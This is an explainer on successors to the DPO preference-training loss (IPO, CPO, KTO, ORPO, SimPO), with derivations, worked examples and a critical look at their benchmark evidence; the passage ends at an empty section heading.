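# Successors to the DPO loss: KTO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, and how they compare

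## The DPO loss and the objections to it in 2023

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked better and one marked worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced it as a simpler form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO aims at the same optimum with a single loss function and no reward model. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, people didn't find data and settings that worked until about the autumn of 2023. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular.

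In 2024 a series of papers proposed replacements for the DPO loss, including CPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Most of the papers reported results equal to or better than DPO's, but it is much less clear how much of each gain came from the new loss and how much from the data, tuning, model size or benchmark. Each successor keeps some parts of the DPO loss and drops others, so it helps to examine the parts of the original first.

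### From preference pairs to a loss

Before any preference training, a pretrained model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, SFT lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, called the policy. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it tends to be lower for long answers.

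The SFT loss has no term that penalizes bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed the effect by fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on only the better answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue preferences. The log-probability of the worse answers also rose, sometimes above that of the better ones, because the model had learned what dialogue looks like but not which replies people preferred.

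A preference pair supplies the missing information: a prompt with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To turn such choices into numbers, RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference alone:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

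When two answers have equal rewards, raters pick each one half the time. With a gap of 1, raters pick the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

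The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy produces. Without it, training could raise the reward while making the text, say, ungrammatical. DPO starts from this objective and solves it analytically in four steps.

1. Divide by $-\beta$ and put both terms under one logarithm. The task is now to minimise the average, under $\pi$, of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$.

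2. The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down by its reward. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, makes it a proper probability distribution. The objective is then a KL divergence from that distribution plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

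3. Solve this for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer.

4. Insert the reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt matters there, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, maximise the likelihood of the recorded preferences, and the result is the DPO loss:

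$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is an answer's log-ratio, the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference. The two terms inside $\sigma$ are implicit rewards, scores computed from the model's own probabilities, and their difference is the margin. Training needs no sampling or reinforcement learning, and Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long.

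### What β and the reference model do

An answer's implicit reward is zero when the policy and the reference model assign it the same probability, and positive when the policy assigns it a higher one, however low both probabilities are. The loss has no separate KL term; the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

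β is the price of moving. To assign a 90% probability to a recorded preference, the model needs a margin of about 2.2. With β = 1 that takes a gap of 2.2 between the two log-ratios, and with β = 0.1 it takes a gap of 22. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets it travel far and perhaps over-optimise.

In an invented example pair, the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10. Logarithms are natural throughout, and β = 0.1.

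| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −24 | −26 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | 10 | −14 | −13 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss on this pair is now lower, so the policy has made some progress on it.

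The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β·σ(−margin). For this pair, σ(−0.3) is about 0.43. The σ factor would exceed 0.5 if the policy had ranked the two answers the wrong way round, and would be close to 0 for a pair with a very large margin. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

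### The costs: paired data, a second model, a prior stage

Most of the complaints about DPO reached print in early 2024, in the papers that proposed the successors. Several concern expense.

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued in *KTO* that such data is scarce and costly to collect, whereas approval or disapproval of a single answer is cheaper and more abundant. Their argument fits feedback from a product's users, but it is weaker when a strong model labels the pairs, which Lambert describes as the usual practice in modern DPO.

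Training also involves a second model, the reference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, say this doubles memory use and processing time, because every answer has to pass through both the policy and the reference. Much of the extra memory use is avoidable. The reference never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them instead of keeping both models loaded. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

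DPO normally starts from an SFT model. When none exists, the standard recipe is to make one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Hong and colleagues objected to having separate stages at all. DPO does not strictly require SFT, but when Ethayarajh and colleagues took models straight from pretraining to DPO, the models wrote much longer answers, rambled and made up entire conversations.

### A reward that is not the likelihood

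Another objection, made by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) in *SimPO*, is that DPO trains on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, but the trained policy generates answers without the reference model. The loss on a pair can therefore be low even when the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer.

The worked pair shows this for whole answers. Its margin is positive, yet the policy gives the rejected answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the probability of the chosen one, largely because the rejected answer is half as long. Meng and colleagues compare average log-probabilities per token instead, which removes most of the effect of length. The chosen answer then scores higher, at −1.2 against −1.4. But if both models' log-probabilities for the chosen answer were lower by 6, at −30 and −32, the DPO margin would still be 0.3, while the policy's average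 for the chosen answer would drop to −1.5, below the rejected one. In their own DPO runs, Meng and colleagues found that the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

It is unclear how much this matters. The DPO derivation yields a reweighted reference model, which does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a much lower probability, a modestly higher reward will not reverse the order. Ordinary sampling also draws one token at a time and does not use the average log-probability of a finished answer, which is used in beam search and in scoring multiple-choice options. Meng and colleagues themselves present it as a hypothesis that this mismatch leads to weaker performance.

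A related weakness is that both probabilities can fall together, because the loss depends only on the gap. If the policy's log-probabilities in the worked pair were −29 and −19, they would be 3 and 6 lower than under the reference, and the loss would again be 0.554. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen answers drifted down.

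### Overfitting, and IPO as the first reply

The 2023 objection came in October, when Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what DPO does if one answer always beats another, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero for every value of β, so the KL penalty, which was supposed to hold the policy near the reference, has no effect in this limit.

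People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one answer and a dataset holds three independent votes, the chance that all three agree is 52%. With a single vote per pair, every preference looks certain. In theory, RLHF has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its reward model never fits the data well enough to produce infinite rewards, and that this imperfect fit regularizes the policy. DPO lost that regularization when it removed the reward model.

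They trace the fault to the quantity that RLHF and DPO implicitly maximise, the log-odds of being preferred. Log-odds have no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, and going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, so the objective pays most for squeezing out the last trace of doubt. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), their replacement, maximises the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, with the same KL penalty. They call its strength τ; it has the role that β has in DPO. The resulting loss is a squared error in the same two log-ratios:

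$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises a policy for overshooting it. In the worked pair, the gap is 2 − (−1) = 3. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 and the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. The loss is zero at a gap of 5 and rises to 9 at a gap of 8, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. The DPO loss at a gap of 8 is about 0.37 and continues to fall as the gap grows.

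The evidence for IPO in the original paper came from toy problems with two to four possible answers and no prompt. In one, Azar and colleagues compared each pair of three answers once, with results that ranked them consistently, and trained for 18,000 steps under ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when the penalty was strong. These tests confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models, where training usually ends long before the loss reaches its limit. Azar and colleagues mentioned early stopping as a partial remedy for DPO and left experiments on language models to future work.

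IPO does not resolve the other complaints. It still needs pairs and a reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not how far each moves from the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect IPO loss does not guarantee that the policy favours the chosen answer. In the worked pair, the reference puts the chosen answer's log-probability 13 below the rejected one's. With τ = 0.1, the optimum narrows that gap by 5, to 8. Only a τ under about 0.038 would reverse the order.

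### The three chat benchmarks

Most claims that one of these losses beats another rest on three tests in which a version of GPT-4 grades the answers. Meng and colleagues list the usual settings:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
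| MT-Bench | 80, each with two turns | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 has a length-controlled score because its judge favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The correction fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. With this correction, the same two requests gave scores of 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

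In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 difficult, mostly technical ones. The judge sees each pair of answers once in each order. For MT-Bench, the oldest of the three, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote ten questions in each of eight categories. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, they found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

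MT-Bench is a coarse measure for comparing losses. Li and colleagues found that it separated only 22.6% of pairs of 20 leading models with confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Copies of one model trained with different losses are probably more alike than those 20 models, and so harder to separate.

IPO scored lower than DPO when Meng and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B with each loss. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.8% and DPO reached 15.1%. When they started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, IPO reached 20.3% and DPO 26.8%. On Arena-Hard, IPO trailed by 2.9 points in the first case and by 0.1 in the second.

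## CPO, KTO and ORPO, January to March 2024

Three losses that appeared between January and March 2024 each removed different parts of the DPO training procedure. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) drops the reference model, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) drops the preference pairs, and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage.

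### CPO: a uniform reference model

Xu and colleagues developed CPO for machine translation. They replace the reference model with a uniform one, which assigns every answer the same probability. The two reference terms in the DPO loss then cancel, and training needs only the policy. CPO also adds an SFT term on the chosen answer. With $\ell(y)$ short for the policy's log-probability of an answer, the loss is

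$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big) + \ell(y_w)\Big]$$

To justify the uniform reference, they prove a bound. Suppose the reference were an ideal policy $\pi_w$ that always produces the chosen answer, so that $\pi_w(y_w|x) = 1$. Up to a constant, the DPO loss on a pair is then

$$-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)^\beta\,\pi_w(y_l|x)^\beta + \pi_\theta(y_l|x)^\beta}$$

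Since $\pi_w(y_l|x)$ is at most 1, replacing it with 1 can only raise the loss, so the result, CPO's first term, is an upper bound on the DPO loss with the ideal reference. This is weaker support than it sounds, because DPO in practice uses the SFT model as its reference. Also, a policy that always produces the chosen answer gives the rejected one a probability of zero, which makes the constant infinite.

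The SFT term comes from a constraint that keeps the policy close to $\pi_w$ in KL divergence. Because $\pi_w$ puts all its probability on the chosen answer, the divergence reduces to $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$. Xu and colleagues give this term a fixed weight of 1.

In the worked pair, the policy's log-probabilities are −24 for the chosen answer and −14 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is −2.4 − (−1.4) = −1, and the preference term is −log σ(−1) ≈ 1.313, compared with 0.554 for DPO. The policy has improved on this pair since training began, but CPO's loss leaves out the starting log-probabilities. It compares the current two directly, which puts the longer chosen answer at a disadvantage. This probably matters less in translation, where two versions of a sentence tend to be about equally long.

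### How much of ALMA-R's gain came from the loss

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. For each pairing of English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, they took 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations. Each source sentence had three translations, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two neural models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three without using a human reference. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen answer, the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, and the middle one was left out.

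KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's output higher than the human reference in 73% of translations into English. This was the CPO paper's main argument against plain SFT, which can only imitate the references.

Training for the new model, ALMA-13B-R, ran for one epoch on about 22,000 pairs and updated only 12 million parameters. The averages below cover the 2021 and 2022 test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

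| Model | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| + SFT on chosen answers | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| + DPO with an SFT term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| + CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

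CPO beat GPT-4 when translating from English and nearly matched it when translating into English, while DPO made the model slightly worse. Most of the difference between the two losses comes from CPO's SFT term. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report that adding this term to DPO recovers 2.67 of CPO's 3.67-point lead on KIWI-XXL from English, and practically all of its lead into English. CPO's uniform reference saves memory and computation, and may add a point when translating from English.

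The choice of rejected answers mattered about as much. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translation that had words deleted and swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translations from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13.

Another problem is that Xu and colleagues used the same two metrics to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the result. When they retrained using each metric alone to choose the pairs, they found similar gains on both. BLEURT, a neural metric from another family, also rose by about one point. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports that optimising a system for one translation metric also distorts correlated metrics, so BLEURT is only a partly independent check. Better evidence comes from four bilingual speakers who rated 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had produced them. They scored ALMA-R higher in 37.5%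 of cases and the original model higher in 22.2%, with ties in the rest.

BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human reference, fell instead, from 31.87 to 27.03 for translation from English. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using BLEU for strong models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, repeated the recipe and traced the drop in word overlap to the human translations among the candidates. In their runs from English, CPO lowered chrF, a similar overlap metric, from 49.49 to 47.69, while SFT on the same chosen answers raised it. Once they removed the human translations, CPO raised chrF too, to 50.67. The gain on KIWI-XXL then shrank from 2.4 points to 0.8, so much of that improvement had also depended on which translations went into the pairs.

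CPO's first author later described another weakness of the method. In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) point out that the two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of most of the words in the chosen one. They call this over-rejection. To address it, they shrink the penalty on the rejected translation when the two have similar average log-probabilities.

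Outside translation, the evidence for CPO is thin. *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) used CPO to train a model that writes search queries for training document rankers. With the original prompts, the average ranking score over four collections was 0.490, compared with 0.531 without CPO training. With different prompts, the score rose to 0.622, mostly because of a gain on one collection. The CPO-trained model also sometimes copied the whole document as its query, and these copies received nearly perfect scores on the paper's relevance measure.

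### KTO: judging one answer at a time

KTO needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. It is a pointwise loss, and its shape comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In their model, people value an outcome by its distance $d$ from a reference point $z_0$, with $d$ positive for a gain and negative for a loss:

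$$v(d) = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain} \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median α was 0.88, which means each additional dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The median λ was 2.25, which means a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues noticed that DPO already has a similar structure, and they defined a family of "human-aware losses" (HALOs) around it. A loss belongs to the family if, apart from a constant, it is a weighted average of

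$$v\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)$$

where $r$ is a scaled log-ratio between policy and reference model, $v$ never decreases, and $Q$ is the distribution of answers that sets the reference point. In DPO, $v$ is log σ and the reference point is the rejected answer's reward. The clipped form of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, also qualifies. There is a quick way to rule a loss out. When the policy equals the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so a HALO must have the same value whatever that model is. CPO and ORPO fail this test because their values depend on the policy's own probabilities.

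KTO replaces the power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. With Δ(y) again standing for an answer's log-ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \Delta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

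where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. If the policy raises the probability of desirable answers in a blunt way that also moves it far from the reference, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require slow sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it within each batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the average is negative. Correctly matched answers would be a poor guide because people often picked them as clear examples of good or bad, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate is biased, and no gradient flows through it.

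For the worked pair, suppose $z_0$ = 0.5 for the batch, β = 0.1 and both weights are 1. The chosen answer's log-ratio is 2, which is 1.5 above $z_0$, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × 1.5) ≈ 0.463. The rejected answer's log-ratio is −1, which is 1.5 below $z_0$, the correct side for a rejected answer, so both losses have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.463.

DPO gives the most weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives the most weight to examples at the reference point and less to those further away in either direction. At β = 0.1, a desirable answer with a log-ratio 50 below the reference point has less than 3% of the maximum weight. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but it may also make the model ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

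The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one and $\lambda_U = 1$, the recommended range for $\lambda_D$ is 10 to 15.

### KTO's tests from 1B to 30B

The main experiments used seven open models, Pythia from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama from 7 to 30 billion, trained on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 judged each model's answer against the answer that would have been the target in SFT.

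Before testing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a much cruder baseline, a version of PPO that never samples new answers and gives every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, though it was unstable and sensitive to its hyperparameters. This suggests that fine-grained rewards contributed little in this setting. Alternatively, there may have been little to gain, since no method improved much on SFT alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

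To train KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without SFT, it beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but not on Pythia. KTO was the only method tested that did about as well without SFT as with it, which it did on the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. All methods used DPO's usual learning rate, which probably lowered KTO's results, since Ethayarajh and colleagues later found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times that rate.

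To check that KTO did not rely on paired data, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, and the model still outperformed DPO. DPO was easy to beat at that size, since preference training added little to SFT. A test on Mistral-7B is more convincing. With only one answer kept per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, KTO won 63.1% of comparisons against the target answers, while DPO with the full data won 60.0%, though the uncertainty was nearly four points either way. In a separate human evaluation with 214 comparisons per method, KTO won 72.9% and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference.

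The largest reported gain was in mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the SFT version of Zephyr for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, then tested it on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Training | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 36.5 | 47.5 |
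| KTO, β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, β = 0.5, λ_D = 1 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| KTO, β = 0.1, λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, β = 0.1, λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO's default settings beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. Doubling one weight cut that lead by 10.5 points, and halving the same weight put KTO far below DPO on the reasoning tasks. The table has only one row for DPO, at a β that Ethayarajh and colleagues had found best in most settings, so it doesn't show how much DPO would have gained from a similar search.

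*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests that KTO handles contradictory feedback better than DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. With β = 0.1, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the DPO policy still favours B, whereas KTO with equal weights keeps pushing towards A. The paper predicts that DPO will do better on clean, consistent preferences, because KTO may underfit. It concludes that no loss is best everywhere, and recommends KTO mainly for data that consists of single judgments or is badly unbalanced.

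### ORPO: preference training during SFT

ORPO keeps the ordinary SFT loss and adds a small penalty for making the rejected answer likely. It can therefore start from a pretrained model and finish in one stage. Hong and colleagues define the probability of an answer through its average log-probability and then convert it to odds:

$$P(y|x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big), \qquad \text{odds}(y|x) = \frac{P(y|x)}{1 - P(y|x)}$$

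$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here λ is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ of prospect theory. In the worked pair the averages are −1.2 and −1.4, which give probabilities of 0.301 and 0.247 and odds of 0.431 and 0.327. The log of the odds ratio is 0.275, so the odds-ratio term is −log σ(0.275) ≈ 0.565. With λ = 0.1, the setting for Mistral-7B, the odds-ratio term adds only 0.057 to an SFT term of 1.2 per token. It pushes the chosen answer's probability up about 6% as strongly as the SFT term does.

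ORPO uses odds because a plain ratio of probabilities was too harsh at this stage, when the model has yet to learn what an answer looks like. In a trial with the same hyperparameters, the plain ratio quickly drove the rejected answers' average log-probability below −4, while with odds this happened only once the model overfitted. The gradient contains the factor 1/(1 − P), which grows with an answer's probability P, from 1.4 at P = 0.3 to 10 at P = 0.9. In explaining the method, Hong and colleagues mistakenly say that this factor amplifies learning when the probability is low.

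The ORPO paper compared the methods on three small models from OPT, Meta's open model family. A separate reward model, trained from OPT-1.3B, scored the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which ORPO's answer scored higher.

| Dataset | Model size | Against SFT | Against RLHF | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
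| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 71.4 | 48.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 85.8 | 50.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 |

ORPO did worse than DPO on the smallest models and better on the largest. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a trend with size, but the comparison covers only three sizes, all tiny by 2024 standards. The training also differed, with up to ten epochs for ORPO and up to three for DPO, though the best checkpoint was kept in each case.

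The controls are weaker at larger sizes. On Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, ORPO scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT followed by DPO scored 0.78%. On Llama-2 7B, ORPO reached 9.44%, but the DPO control and the model trained with SFT alone both produced text that could not be graded, which points to a fault in the set-up rather than in the DPO loss. The DPO runs also used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the default Ethayarajh and colleagues give for models of about this size.

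The headline results came from Mistral-7B. Mistral-ORPO-α scored 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2 and Mistral-ORPO-β scored 12.20%, compared with 10.99% for Zephyr-β, which was trained from the same base model with SFT and then DPO. These win rates are not length-corrected, and each has an uncertainty of about one point. The α and β models differ only in that β was trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Cleaning the data added 0.87 points, more than the 0.34 that separate the α model from Zephyr-β. Zephyr-β also used different SFT data, so the comparison is between whole training recipes.

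On MT-Bench, setting the weight λ to 1.0 instead of 0.1 gave better results in humanities and role-play, but worse ones in maths, reasoning and information extraction. At the higher value, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training, as they can under DPO.

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO only with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and acknowledge this narrow choice as a limitation. They cite IPO and KTO but did not test them, nor did they test CPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues included ORPO in their Zephyr comparison, where it scored 5.0% on AlpacaEval 2, behind DPO at 7.8% and KTO at 12.5%. They started ORPO training from a model that had already been through SFT, the stage ORPO was designed to replace, and trained for one epoch.

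## SimPO and the first side-by-side comparisons, April to December 2024

The CPO, KTO and ORPO papers mostly compared their own loss with DPO and left out the other new losses. During the rest of 2024, researchers began to train the same model with several of the losses and rank the results. In May, Meng and colleagues published one of these comparisons along with a new loss, Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which scored higher than all the others on AlpacaEval 2.

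### Average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO grew out of the complaint that DPO trains on a ratio of two models' probabilities, while only one of those models writes the answers. Its implicit reward is the policy's average log-probability, multiplied by β, with no reference model. Meng and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and subtract a target margin γ from the difference between the two answers. With $\ell(y)$ again standing for the policy's log-probability of an answer and $|y|$ for its number of tokens, the loss is

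$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\ell(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\ell(y_l) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

This is CPO's preference term with length normalisation and a margin added. CPO's SFT term is gone.

In the worked pair, the averages are −1.2 for the chosen answer and −1.4 for the rejected one. With β = 2, the rewards are −2.4 and −2.8, a gap of 0.4. Subtracting γ = 0.5 leaves −0.1, and the loss is −log σ(−0.1) ≈ 0.744. The policy ranks the pair correctly, but by less than the margin. β is much larger here than in DPO because it multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum over the whole answer.

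The rewards differ by γ when the average log-probabilities differ by γ/β, so γ/β is the target gap. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, which puts the target between 0.2 and 0.75. At 0.2, a typical token of the chosen answer is about 1.2 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, and at 0.75 about 2.1 times. The targets in their own experiments ranged more widely, from 0.12 for one Mistral model to 0.8 for another.

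The target is soft, so when a pair reaches it, the gradient still has half its maximum weight. Beyond the target the gradient shrinks but never changes sign, whereas IPO pulls the policy back when it overshoots. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) objects that continuing to push past the target raises a model's confidence whether or not the chosen answer is true.

Length normalisation also changes which pairs influence training most. In DPO every token contributes equally to the gradient, so long answers produce larger updates. SimPO divides each answer's contribution by its length.

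SimPO's loss had no derivation like DPO's when it appeared. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) supplied part of one in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where α is the strength of the bonus. Following the rest of the DPO derivation gives a reward of α log π. This matches DPO with a uniform reference model, so it supports CPO's preference term equally well. They describe the length normalisation and the margin as empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

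### Four setups and unequal searches

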